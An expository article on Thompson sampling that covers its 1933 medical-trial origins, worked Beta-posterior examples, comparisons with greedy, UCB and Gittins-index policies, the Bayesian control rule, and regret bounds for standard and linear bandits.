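# Thompson sampling for choosing actions and for deciding when to defer

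## What is Thompson sampling, and what problem does it solve?

Thompson sampling is a rule for choosing actions when the chooser does not know how well each action works. The chooser draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, so a hypothesis it thinks is 30% likely is drawn 30% of the time. It then takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It updates its beliefs based on the result and draws again for the next choice. William R. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for medical trials. Researchers mostly ignored it for about seventy-five years, but internet companies now use it to pick advertisements and recommendations.

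### Thompson's question

A doctor has two treatments for the same disease, both with unknown success rates, and a steady stream of patients. In the usual trial, the doctor splits the patients evenly and chooses a winner only at the end, so half the patients get the worse treatment even after early results have made it fairly clear which one that is. If the doctor instead moves everyone to whichever treatment is ahead, a good treatment that happens to fail its first two patients might never be tried again.

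Thompson wanted something between these. His motive was ethical. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson, 2026) quotes his hope for "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". He proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one.

The doctor's problem is the simplest case of what researchers now call a bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. In a bandit, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") whose rewards it does not know, and sees only the reward of the arm it chose. The arms behave the same way each time, whatever the agent chose before. The agent has to trade off exploitation, choosing the arm that looks best now, against exploration, trying other arms in case one of them is better.

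A hypothesis is one complete description of how the environment responds to actions. For two treatments that either work or fail, it is just a pair of success rates, $(\theta_A, \theta_B)$. The prior is the agent's probability for each hypothesis before it sees any evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{data} \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(\text{data} \mid h')}$$

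Hypotheses that gave the observed results a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it.

### The algorithm

Each round has three steps.

1. Sample: draw one hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Act: take the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Update: observe the result and apply Bayes' rule to get the new posterior.

Because the draw comes from the posterior, the chance that the agent picks an arm equals the posterior probability that the arm is best. Thompson proposed this in 1933, and it is why the rule is also called probability matching. The agent draws a plausible success *rate* for each arm and compares the rates. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, warn against the common misreading that the agent simulates an outcome for each arm ("this patient recovers, that one doesn't") and compares those.

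Thompson sampling also avoids a great deal of computation. Russo and colleagues give the example of a commuter learning the fastest way to work through a road network with 184,756 possible routes. Calculating the probability that each route is the fastest would be laborious. Instead, the commuter draws one plausible average travel time for every stretch of road, runs an ordinary shortest-path algorithm on those times, drives the resulting route, and updates their beliefs about the stretches they drove. The commuter still chooses each route with the probability that it is the fastest, without having to calculate that probability.

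### A worked example

Each treatment starts with a uniform prior, under which every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This prior is Beta(1,1), a special case of the beta distribution Beta($\alpha, \beta$), whose density at success rate $\theta$ is proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$ and whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The beta distribution is convenient here because Bayes' rule only requires adding one to $\alpha$ for each success and one to $\beta$ for each failure.

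Suppose treatment A has had 8 successes and 2 failures, and treatment B has had one of each. The posteriors are Beta(9,3) for A, with mean 0.75, and Beta(2,2) for B, with mean 0.5. B's posterior is wide because only two patients have received it. If the draws from the posteriors are 0.71 for A and 0.58 for B, the next patient gets A. If they are 0.66 and 0.81, the patient gets B.

Thompson worked out how often B wins. Write $r$ for successes, $s$ for failures and $n = r + s$ for patients on each treatment. Then

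$$P(\theta_B > \theta_A \mid \text{data}) = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{r_B} \binom{r_A + r_B - i}{r_A}\binom{s_A + s_B + 1 + i}{s_A}}{\binom{n_A + n_B + 2}{n_A + 1}}$$

With the numbers above, the numerator is $9 \times 6 + 1 \times 10 = 64$ and the denominator is 364. The fraction is 16/91, or about 17.6%, so B gets a little more than one patient in six.

One more success on B would raise that share to about 27%, and one more failure would cut it to about 8%. Eight more failures would make B's posterior Beta(2,10) and its chance of beating A 672 in 705,432, or about 0.1%. This calculation holds A's record fixed for simplicity, although in a real trial A would be getting most of the patients in the meantime. Nobody has to decide when to drop B, because its share approaches zero, without ever reaching it, as the evidence against B builds up.

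Thompson had no computer, so he built a machine to do the sampling. *On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes a cardboard box lid folded into a triangle and filled with ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate. For the example above, he would have used 11 bright balls for A and 3 dull ones for B, one more than the number of patients on each treatment. He would have shuffled them, let them roll into a line, and read from the left. The next patient would have received A if three bright balls (one more than A's failures) appeared before two dull ones (one more than B's failures).

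This procedure chooses A with probability exactly 75/91. If 11 points are placed at random between 0 and 1, the third from the left follows a Beta(3,9) distribution, which is the posterior for A's *failure* rate. The second of three such points follows Beta(2,2), the posterior for B's. So checking which ball comes first is equivalent to checking which sampled failure rate is lower. Thompson suggested the same box for more than two treatments, but would not say that it still gave each one the probability that it was best. The same argument shows that it does.

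He then ran experiments with the box. In four runs of 40 patients each, a treatment that always failed competed with one that failed half the time. The useless treatment received 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, where an even split would have given it 20. Failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2 are harder to tell apart, and in two runs of 100 patients each with those rates, the worse treatment received 23 and 14. The experiments were tiny, and Thompson himself called the machine crude, but the worse treatment received well under half the patients in each of these runs.

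Thompson also calculated the risk that the rule gives the next patient the worse treatment. If $P$ is the probability that A is better and $Q = 1 - P$, that risk is $2PQ$, or about 29% in the example. An even split would make it 50%, and giving everyone the current leader would make it 17.6%. So for the next patient alone, Thompson sampling is worse than giving the current leader. The extra eleven percentage points of risk come from gathering information about B, which makes sense only if later patients will benefit from it. Thompson defended matching the probabilities on grounds of symmetry, because it makes the risk of wrongly giving A equal to the risk of wrongly giving B. This symmetry doesn't show that the rule explores the right amount, and arguments for that came much later.

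### How to measure success

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. "Always give A" is a policy, and so is Thompson sampling. The standard measure of a policy's performance in a bandit is its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Write $\theta_k$ for the average reward that arm $k$ pays, and $A_t$ for the agent's choice in round $t$. Then over $T$ rounds

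$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\max_k \theta_k - \theta_{A_t}\right)\right]$$

If the true success rates are 0.75 and 0.5, each patient given the worse treatment adds 0.25 to the regret, so ten such patients mean 2.5 fewer expected recoveries. Regret grows in proportion to $T$ under a policy that keeps making the same mistake, and more slowly under one that learns.

Regret depends on the true environment, so a policy can have low regret for one pair of success rates and high regret for another. Bayesian regret averages regret over environments drawn from the prior. The formula is the same, except that the expectation is also taken over $\theta$.

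Many problems are not bandits, because actions do change the situation. A drug may leave the patient weaker and rule out surgery next month. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), an environment with states in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, with probabilities $P(s', r \mid s, a)$. An agent in an MDP has to care about where its actions lead, so it needs a measure that looks ahead. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected total reward from following it:

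$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less and keeps the infinite sum finite. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

A policy that maximizes expected discounted reward can still do badly on regret, even in a bandit. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) discusses the Gittins index, a policy from 1979 that achieves this maximum by treating the agent's posterior as the state of an MDP and solving that MDP exactly. The policy eventually settles on one arm for good, because a discounting agent reaches a point where more exploration is no longer worth the delay. With positive probability, it settles on the wrong arm. Regret counts every round equally, so by that standard this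 is a serious failure, since the losses then continue forever at the same rate.

Thompson sampling is a heuristic that does not solve that MDP or any other planning problem over the agent's future beliefs. As Qu and colleagues point out, the agent has a full posterior but uses a single draw from it. The method's success therefore needs explaining.

### Neglect and revival

The bandit problem became well known without Thompson's solution to it. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its definitive formulation in 1952, and in 1985 he and Tze Leung Lai introduced regret as the quantity to minimize. Their work led to the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which became the standard approach. In these, the agent picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate of its reward. Thompson's rule stayed obscure, although Russo and colleagues note that other researchers independently rediscovered it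 several times. It also spread to harder settings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits Malcolm Strens with a version for MDPs in 2000, and Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun with the first proposal for general environments in 2010.

Two papers from industry revived interest in Thompson sampling. Scott (2010), who worked at Google, presented it as "randomized probability matching" in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, and argued that advances in Bayesian computation had made it easy to apply to almost any kind of payoff. A year later, Chapelle and Li tested it on simulated and real data at Yahoo in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*. They found it highly competitive and called it "surprisingly unpopular in the literature". Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, gave the first proof that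 its expected regret grows only logarithmically with time. In 2017, Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users.

Thompson sampling suited websites better than it suited hospitals. Scott (2014), in *Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy*, gives an economic reason: the main cost of an online experiment is the reward lost by showing people the worse version, not finding people to experiment on. Thompson sampling is designed to keep that loss small.

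Medicine, for which Thompson designed the rule, has been much slower to adopt it. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that trials which shift patients toward the better-performing arm remain rare and disputed. They quote the statistician Peter Thall, who advises anyone offered such a design to "Just Say No". A trial has to support a reliable conclusion as well as treat its patients well, and groups of very unequal size can make the conclusion less reliable. Two well-known cancer trials, I-SPY 2 and BATTLE, did use such designs.

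Sokolova and colleagues describe a compromise by Thall himself and Kyle Wathen. It raises each arm's probability of being best to a power $\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives an even split, $\tau = 1$ gives Thompson's rule, and a very large $\tau$ assigns every patient to the arm currently in the lead. With $\tau = 1/2$, treatment B in the worked example would get about 32% of patients instead of 17.6%.

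### Acting and handing over

In all these cases the agent only decides which action to take. Some agents must first decide whether to choose the action themselves. A trainee doctor, for example, can pick a treatment or ask a senior colleague to pick. The colleague is a mentor (also called an advisor, expert or demonstrator), which is another policy, often a human, that can choose an action for the agent. When the agent defers, it lets the mentor choose the current action and observes the choice.

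Uncertainty can be a reason to experiment or a reason to defer, depending on how much harm a wrong guess could do. Someone unsure which advertisement works better has good reason to try both, since a wrong guess loses one click. If a wrong guess could kill a patient, the same uncertainty is a reason to ask a colleague.

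## Why does acting on one random guess explore well?

Russo and colleagues give an example with three arms, each of which pays either 1 or nothing. The agent started from uniform priors and has tried arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and arm 3 five times with 2 successes. It is nearly certain that arm 1 succeeds about 60% of the time and arm 2 about 40%, but arm 3's rate could easily be 20% or 70%.

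Only arm 3 is worth testing further. Thompson sampling picks arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%, which match each arm's posterior probability of being the best. If the next trial of arm 3 fails, its share drops to about 10%. If its record reaches 8 successes in 20 trials, its share is about 4%, and with 14 successes in 20 it is about 80%. The agent keeps testing an arm as long as it might be the best, but less often as that becomes less likely.

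### Greedy and epsilon-greedy choice

A greedy agent always takes the arm with the highest estimated reward. In the example, that is arm 1. After a thousand trials its estimate will hardly move, so the agent will probably never try arm 3 again.

Greedy choice also does badly from a fresh start. Russo and colleagues simulated arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, running each rule ten thousand times for a thousand rounds. Untried arms have an estimated success rate of 0.5, so a greedy agent leaves its first arm only if failures on that arm come to outnumber successes. The chance that they never do is 4/7 for the 0.7 arm and 3/4 for the 0.8 arm. With a random starting arm, at least 44% of greedy agents therefore never try the best arm. Thompson sampling chose the best arm in the final round of the vast majority of runs.

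An epsilon-greedy agent makes the greedy choice most of the time but picks an arm at random with a small probability $\epsilon$. This prevents it from getting stuck on one arm, but it randomly tries arm 2 as often as arm 3. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a thousand rounds include about 33 of these trials of arm 2, each losing 0.2 in expected reward, although there is already enough data to tell that arm 2 is worse than arm 1. The waste grows with the number of bad arms and continues unless someone reduces $\epsilon$ over time.

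### Upper confidence bounds

In the standard UCB algorithm for rewards between 0 and 1, the agent picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_k + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_k}}$$

where $\hat\mu_k$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_k$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the number of rounds. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In the three-arm example the scores are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the agent tries arm 3. If arm 3 went on succeeding 40% of the time, the agent would choose it about 140 more times in a row before returning to arm 1.

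UCB can explore too much, and the usual remedy is to shrink its exploration bonus. Russo and colleagues simulated a system that recommends 10 of 50 items in each round. Without any tuning, Thompson sampling had a total regret of 183, against 711 for standard UCB. Shrinking the bonus to a tenth of its size cut UCB's regret to 160, but the best scale depends on the problem and on how long it lasts.

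Thompson sampling also produces optimism, but by chance. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (Abeille and Lazaric, 2016) analyzes bandits whose rewards are a linear function of the arm's features, and its proof relies on the draw having a fixed probability of being optimistic. This suggests that the pessimistic draws are useless. Chapelle and Li tested a variant that replaces any draw below an arm's mean with the mean, and found only a marginal gain. They suggest that with many arms, the winning draw is probably optimistic anyway.

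### The Bayes-optimal plan

None of these rules calculates what an experiment is worth. Planning over the agent's future beliefs would. For arms that succeed or fail, the value of having beliefs $b$ is

$$V(b) = \max_k \Big\{ \mu_k + \gamma\big[\mu_k V(b^{+}_{k}) + (1-\mu_k) V(b^{-}_{k})\big] \Big\}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the expected success rate of arm $k$, and $b^{+}_k$ and $b^{-}_k$ are the agent's beliefs after a success or a failure on that arm. A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal, because no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward under the prior.

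Planning ahead is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. A formula in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives about 1.1 billion evaluations of $V$ for planning 100 patients ahead with three treatments. The Gittins index reduces this to roughly 4,900, however many treatments there are, because it gives each treatment a score that depends on that treatment alone. Choosing the treatment with the highest score is Bayes-optimal.

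Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain the index as a comparison between each uncertain option and an equivalent certain one. For a bandit, the certain option is a guaranteed payment per round, which the agent can switch to at any time. An arm's index is the payment at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the guarantee now and trying the arm first. With a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues put the index of an untried arm at 0.870. An arm with five successes and five failures has the same expected success rate of 0.5 but an index of only 0.650, because the agent has less to learn from it.

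In the three-arm example, arm 3's index is 0.649 and arm 1's is just above 0.6, so the optimal plan is to try arm 3. A single failure would cut arm 3's index to 0.580. The agent would then go back to arm 1, almost certainly for good, because it discounts the future, even though there would still be about a 10% chance that arm 3 is better.

In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008; journal version 2010), Ortega and Braun tested how much this planning improves performance. They averaged a thousand runs of a thousand rounds each on ten-armed bandits with uniformly drawn success rates. The Gittins policy did significantly better early on, but Thompson sampling caught up and ended with essentially the same performance. The epsilon-greedy agent stalled, choosing the best arm only about 60% of the time. Computing the Gittins indices in advance took several hours, while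 Thompson sampling needed no precomputation.

The Gittins index is also optimal only when arms stay unchanged while the agent is not using them and trying one arm reveals nothing about the others. Scully and Terenin mention that the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore calls this the "miraculous case". In other cases, the Bayes-optimal plan is usually too hard to compute.

### Exploration without a plan

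Thompson sampling does no such planning, so what a trial of arm 3 might teach plays no part in the choice. Qu and colleagues worked out what the rule does optimize when there are two arms. Let $x$ be the expected reward of the next choice, which lies between the two posterior means and is higher the more often the agent picks the current leader. They proved that Thompson sampling gives the $x$ that minimizes

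$$\big(\mathbb{E}\max(\theta_1,\theta_2) - x\big)^2 + \nu x, \qquad \nu = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\theta_1-\theta_2,\ \mathrm{sign}(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big)$$

The first term alone would make the agent greedy. The second penalizes greed in proportion to $\nu$, the product of $4P(1-P)$ and the average loss from picking the wrong arm, where $P$ is the probability that arm 1 is better. So the penalty is large when the agent can't tell which arm is better and would lose a lot by choosing wrong, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain. If $\nu$ is multiplied by any constant other than 1, there is some prior under which the agent commits permanently to one arm while the other might still be better.

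However, $\nu$ measures how unsure the agent is, which can differ from how much it would learn from a trial. Qu and colleagues give the example of two arms, one with posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 10, the other with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1. The first arm has the higher expected reward and offers far more to learn, yet Thompson sampling picks the second about 42% of the time. In some problems, Thompson sampling performs much worse because it doesn't account for how much the agent would learn from each action.

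### Why the agent samples a whole hypothesis

When actions have nothing in common, drawing a separate success rate for each one is the same as drawing a complete hypothesis, but this isn't true when they share unknown parts. Suppose two routes to work cross the same bridge, which takes anywhere from 20 to 60 minutes on average, with every value equally likely. The rest of the journey takes 10 minutes on the first route and 12 on the second, so the first is always faster. A commuter who draws a single bridge time and uses it for both routes always takes the first. A commuter who draws a total time for each route separately, as if they crossed different bridges, takes the slower route about 45% of the time. Only the first commuter chooses each route with the probability that it is the faster one.

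The road network with 184,756 routes has the same structure on a larger scale. The first stretch of any trip is part of half the routes, so one drive changes the commuter's beliefs about at least 92,378 of them. In ten thousand simulations of this network, Russo and colleagues found that Thompson sampling quickly came close to the best route. Epsilon-greedy learned far more slowly because it explored by choosing routes at random, and most of those had no real chance of being the fastest.

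A hypothesis can also describe how observations are related. In a second version, some delays affected every road, as bad weather does, and others affected half the network. A commuter who accounted for these shared delays did substantially better than one who treated each road's delay as independent, because a slow trip on a snowy day is weak evidence against the roads on that route.

### The Bayesian control rule

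Ortega and Braun derived the same rule from a different starting point. They imagined a designer who has a list of possible environments and, for each environment $m$, an expert that knows how to behave in it. The designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face but has a prior $P(m)$. They looked for the agent that comes closest, on average, to the right expert.

They measured closeness by relative entropy. For an expert with probabilities $P_m(x)$ and an agent with probabilities $P(x)$, this is

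$$\sum_x P_m(x) \log_2 \frac{P_m(x)}{P(x)}$$

Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits needed to record events that follow the expert's probabilities with a code designed for the agent's probabilities. Ortega and Braun summed it over all actions and observations, averaged it over the environments, and looked for the agent with the smallest total. If the agent only observes, the solution is standard Bayesian prediction, which averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

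An agent should not treat its own actions as evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose it gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that treatment A is better and that treatment B is better. The expert for the first always gives A, and the expert for the second always gives B. The agent randomly draws the first hypothesis and gives A. If it counts that action as evidence, Bayes' rule makes the first hypothesis certain before the patient has responded, because A was certain under the first hypothesis and impossible under the second. The agent then gives A forever because of one random draw.

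Ortega's web page *Thompson Sampling & Bayesian Control Rule* makes the same point with a barometer. Rising mercury is evidence of good weather, unless someone has pumped it up. In the theory of causality, pumping it up is an intervention, an act that sets a variable directly, regardless of its usual causes. The agent's choice of treatment is also an intervention, because it came from the agent's own random draw. The choice is therefore not evidence about which treatment works, and the agent should give it probability 1 under every hypothesis.

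With past actions treated this way, the minimization has a unique solution, which Ortega and Braun call the Bayesian control rule:

$$P(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \sum_m P(a_t \mid m, \text{history})\, v_m, \qquad v_m \propto P(m)\prod_{\tau<t} P(o_\tau \mid m, \text{history up to } a_\tau)$$

The weights $v_m$ depend on how well each hypothesis predicted the observations $o_\tau$ given the actions, but not on the probabilities of the actions themselves. To follow the rule, the agent draws an environment with probability $v_m$ and does what that environment's expert would do. If the experts maximize reward, this is Thompson sampling.

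The derivation explains why the agent should randomize, but it doesn't show that the rule earns the most reward. Ortega says the rule is optimal for compressing the record of actions and observations but does not maximize expected utility. An expert that knows its environment has no reason to experiment, so an agent built to resemble such experts never experiments in order to learn. It learns only because its uncertainty leads it to copy different experts at different times.

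Even this doesn't always lead the agent to the right behavior. Ortega and Braun proved that it does for a finite list of environments under two conditions. First, the evidence must build up in a stable way, whichever experts the agent has been copying. Second, if following the right expert would never expose some false hypothesis, that hypothesis's expert must end up acting as the right one does.

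### The experiments that revived the method

In 2011, Chapelle and Li simulated bandits with 10 or 100 arms. The best arm had a success probability of 0.5, and the others were lower by 0.02 or 0.1. Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB, even though they gave UCB a tighter confidence bound than the original one. Thompson sampling's regret also grew at close to the slowest rate that theory allows.

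They then delayed the feedback, as on real websites, where results arrive in batches. The simulation had ten items, occasionally replaced by new ones, and ran for a million rounds. With immediate feedback, the regret was 24,145 for UCB and 9,105 for Thompson sampling. When feedback came only every thousand rounds, it rose to 226,220 for UCB and 59,256 for Thompson sampling. UCB is deterministic, so it repeats the same choice, good or bad, until the next batch arrives. Thompson sampling makes a new draw each time, so it spreads its choices over the plausible arms.

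The advertising experiment used real users, web pages and ads from Yahoo, but simulated the clicks, because nobody knows whether a user would have clicked on an ad they never saw. About 13,000 page visits arrived each hour for four days, and each had an average of 1,364 ads to choose from. Every rule used the same model of click probabilities, updated hourly. Chapelle and Li also tried narrowing the spread of the draws to reduce exploration.

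| Rule | Settings | Click-through regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | spread × 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4.45, 3.72, 3.81 |
| LinUCB (UCB for this kind of model) | bonus × 0.5, 1, 2 | 4.99, 4.22, 4.14 |
| Epsilon-greedy | ε = 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 | 5.05, 4.98, 5.22 |
| Greedy | none | 5.00 |
| Random | none | 31.95 |

Thompson sampling did best, but greedy choice came close. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of users and pages made even the greedy rule try different ads. Halving the spread helped slightly here. It often helped in their simulations too, but there it also made very bad runs more likely.

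Their last test used real clicks. For seven days in June 2009, a random sample of visitors to Yahoo's front page saw an article picked at random from a pool of about 20, which produced more than 34 million recorded visits. Because the articles were picked at random, the researchers could estimate without bias how often visitors would have clicked under each rule. They updated the rules' models every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. UCB did well with short delays between updates but got much worse as the delay grew. Thompson sampling was competitive at every delay, and significantly better than the other rules when the delay was an hour.

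## How much reward does it lose in a bandit?

Good results at Yahoo might not carry over to other problems, but researchers have proved limits on Thompson sampling's regret in bandits that hold for every fixed set of success rates. The agent starts from a uniform prior, but the proofs don't assume that the true rates were drawn from it, so the limits hold even if that prior is a poor guide to the arms.

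### The least a good policy can lose

"Always give A" has zero regret whenever A is the better treatment, and terrible regret otherwise. To exclude such policies, Lai and Robbins considered only those whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$, on every set of arms. In 1985 they proved that every such policy satisfies

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T}\;\ge\;\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\Delta_k}{D(\theta_k,\theta^*)}$$

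Here $\theta^*$ is the best arm's success rate and $\Delta_k = \theta^*-\theta_k$ is the gap between it and arm $k$. $D$ is relative entropy, this time with natural logarithms. For arms that succeed or fail, it is

$$D(\theta_k,\theta^*) = \theta_k\ln\frac{\theta_k}{\theta^*} + (1-\theta_k)\ln\frac{1-\theta_k}{1-\theta^*}$$

Suppose two arms have success rates of 0.6 and 0.5. Then $D(0.5, 0.6)$ is about 0.0204, and the leading term of the regret is $0.1/0.0204$, or about 4.9, times $\ln T$. Over a million rounds, that is about 68 lost successes, compared with 50,000 if the rounds were split evenly between the arms.

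The logarithm reflects how sure the agent must be before it neglects an arm. To neglect the 0.5 arm, it has to rule out a true rate just above 0.6. Each trial of the arm typically multiplies the odds in favor of 0.5 over 0.6 by about 1.02. Wrongly neglecting the best arm loses an amount proportional to $T$, so the agent must keep the chance of that mistake to about one in $T$. Reaching odds of a million to one takes about 677 trials, each losing 0.1.

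### How Thompson sampling matches the limit

For two arms, the 2011 proof by Agrawal and Goyal gave a regret of order $\ln T/\Delta + 1/\Delta^3$, which grows with $T$ at the right rate but has too large a constant. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, gave the first proof that the rule achieves the Lai-Robbins constant for arms that succeed or fail. A few months later, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, reached the same constant by a simpler route. For $K$ arms and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, they proved

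$$\text{Regret}(T) \le (1+\epsilon)\sum_{k:\,\Delta_k>0}\frac{\Delta_k \ln T}{D(\theta_k,\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

The last term does not grow with $T$, though it hides factors that can be large when arms are close together.

The usual proof for UCB relies on its bonus, which makes the agent unlikely to underestimate the best arm. That proof does not work for Thompson sampling, because the best arm's draw falls below its true rate about half the time, however much data the agent has. Agrawal and Goyal therefore had to show that an underestimated best arm still gets a high draw often enough for the agent to correct its estimate.

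For the arms with rates 0.6 and 0.5, we can set a threshold between them at 0.55. After the agent has tried the worse arm a number of times proportional to $\ln T$, that arm's draws almost always stay below the threshold. These trials produce the logarithmic term in the bound, and their number approaches the Lai-Robbins figure as the threshold moves up toward 0.6. From then on, the agent picks the best arm whenever that arm's draw exceeds 0.55. The probability of such a draw, $p$, stays the same until the agent tries the best arm again, because that arm's posterior doesn't change until then. The agent therefore picks the worse arm at most $(1-p)/p$ times, on average, before it returns to the best arm.

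If the best arm fails its first $j$ trials, its posterior is Beta$(1, j+1)$ and $p = 0.45^{\,j+1}$. After five failures, $p$ is about 0.8% and the average wait is up to 119 rounds. But the chance of five straight failures is only about 1%, so this case adds about 1.2 wrong choices to the expected total. Ten straight failures give an average wait of up to 6,500 rounds, but they happen in only about one run in 9,500, so this case adds about 0.7 wrong choices. Each further failure multiplies the wait by about 2.2 and divides the probability of the case by 2.5. Agrawal and Goyal proved that the sum over all possible records of the best arm is finite and does not depend on $T$.

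Kaufmann and colleagues proved a stronger fact about the best arm. The probability that the agent has tried it fewer than $t^b$ times by round $t$, where $b$ is a suitable number between 0 and 1, falls so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite. If the agent has tried the arm that rarely, there was a stretch of about $t^{1-b}$ rounds in which it never tried the arm. The arm's posterior stayed the same throughout that stretch, and every independent draw from it was too low to win.

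In their simulations of two-armed bandits lasting 10,000 rounds, Thompson sampling had lower regret than KL-UCB, a version of UCB that also achieves the Lai-Robbins constant. On a bandit with ten arms, all with success rates of 10% or less, it did best of all the algorithms they compared. Some algorithms had an average regret below the Lai-Robbins formula, which is possible because the formula is a limit only for very large $T$. The figure of 68 above is therefore a guide to the size of the loss, and a good policy could lose somewhat less in a million rounds.

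### Arms that are nearly tied

The logarithmic formula is useless when the gap is tiny. For success rates of 0.5001 and 0.5, it gives a loss of about 69,000 over a million rounds, but an agent that always picked the worse arm would lose only 100.

Agrawal and Goyal proved a second bound that covers all success rates at once, which Chapelle and Li had posed as an open problem. Thompson sampling's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. The agent tries an arm with gap $\Delta$ about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, which adds about $\ln T/\Delta$ to the regret. The arm also can't add more than $\Delta T$, the loss from choosing it in every round. The agent detects large gaps quickly, and tiny gaps lose little reward per round, so the worst case is in between, at a gap of about $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$. For two arms and a million rounds, that is about 0.005.

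No policy can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every bandit. Ignoring constants, Thompson sampling's regret is at most $\sqrt{\ln T}$ times this bound, a factor of 3.7 at a million rounds. The standard UCB algorithm has a guarantee of the same order as Thompson sampling's.

### Linear bandits

A bound that grows with the number of arms isn't much help when there are thousands of advertisements. In a linear bandit, each action has $d$ numbers that describe it, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent draws one set of weights each round and can learn about many actions from every trial.

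If the true weights come from the prior, Thompson sampling's regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ on average, up to logarithms. Agrawal and Goyal's *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (2012) gave the first guarantee for fixed weights, a weaker bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, or $d\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for $N$ actions if that is smaller, again up to logarithms. With 100 features, the extra $\sqrt d$ makes the $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ bound ten times worse. Linear versions of UCB achieve $d\sqrt{T}$ for fixed weights, up to logarithms.

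The extra factor comes from widening the posterior. The standard proofs, such as Abeille and Lazaric's, rely on each draw having a fixed chance of being optimistic. With $d$ unknown weights, the agent's estimate can easily be off by about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations. A draw also lands about $\sqrt d$ standard deviations from the estimate, but in a random direction, so it moves only about one standard deviation in the direction that would correct the error. Researchers therefore widen the posterior by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, plus a logarithmic factor, to restore the fixed chance of optimism. The agent then explores more, and the bound grows accordingly.

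In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) showed that some problems don't need this. If the set of possible actions is smooth and curved everywhere, like a ball, ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$ for any fixed weights. No policy can do better than order $d\sqrt T$ on a ball, so Thompson sampling is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible regret there.

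The proof doesn't need optimistic draws. When the action set is a ball, slightly changing the direction of the drawn weights also slightly changes the best action. The agent's choices therefore vary in every direction, and it learns about all the weights, even from pessimistic draws. This variation loses little reward, because an action close to the best one earns almost as much. If the set has corners instead, the same corner can be the best action for a wide range of weights, so different draws may lead to the same choice.

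For other sets of actions, widening can be necessary. Abeille and colleagues describe problems, due to Hamidi and Bayati and to Zhang, in which ordinary linear Thompson sampling has regret proportional to $T$. These problems include a bad arm that gives the agent no information, so its beliefs don't change and it keeps choosing that arm. This is compatible with the better Bayesian rate, because an average over the prior can stay low even if the agent does very badly on a few problems. Nobody has yet found exactly which sets of actions make the gap real and which have a gap only because of how the proofs work. The version with the general guarantee explores more than the one people usually want to run.

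When the reward is a click, the weighted sum has to be converted into a probability, because it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A generalised linear bandit does this by passing the sum through a curve. A good bound for this bandit should shrink when the best arm's reward has little variance. If the best advertisement gets a click 1% of the time, the standard deviation is about a fifth of what it would be at 50%, so the main term of the bound should also be about a fifth as large.

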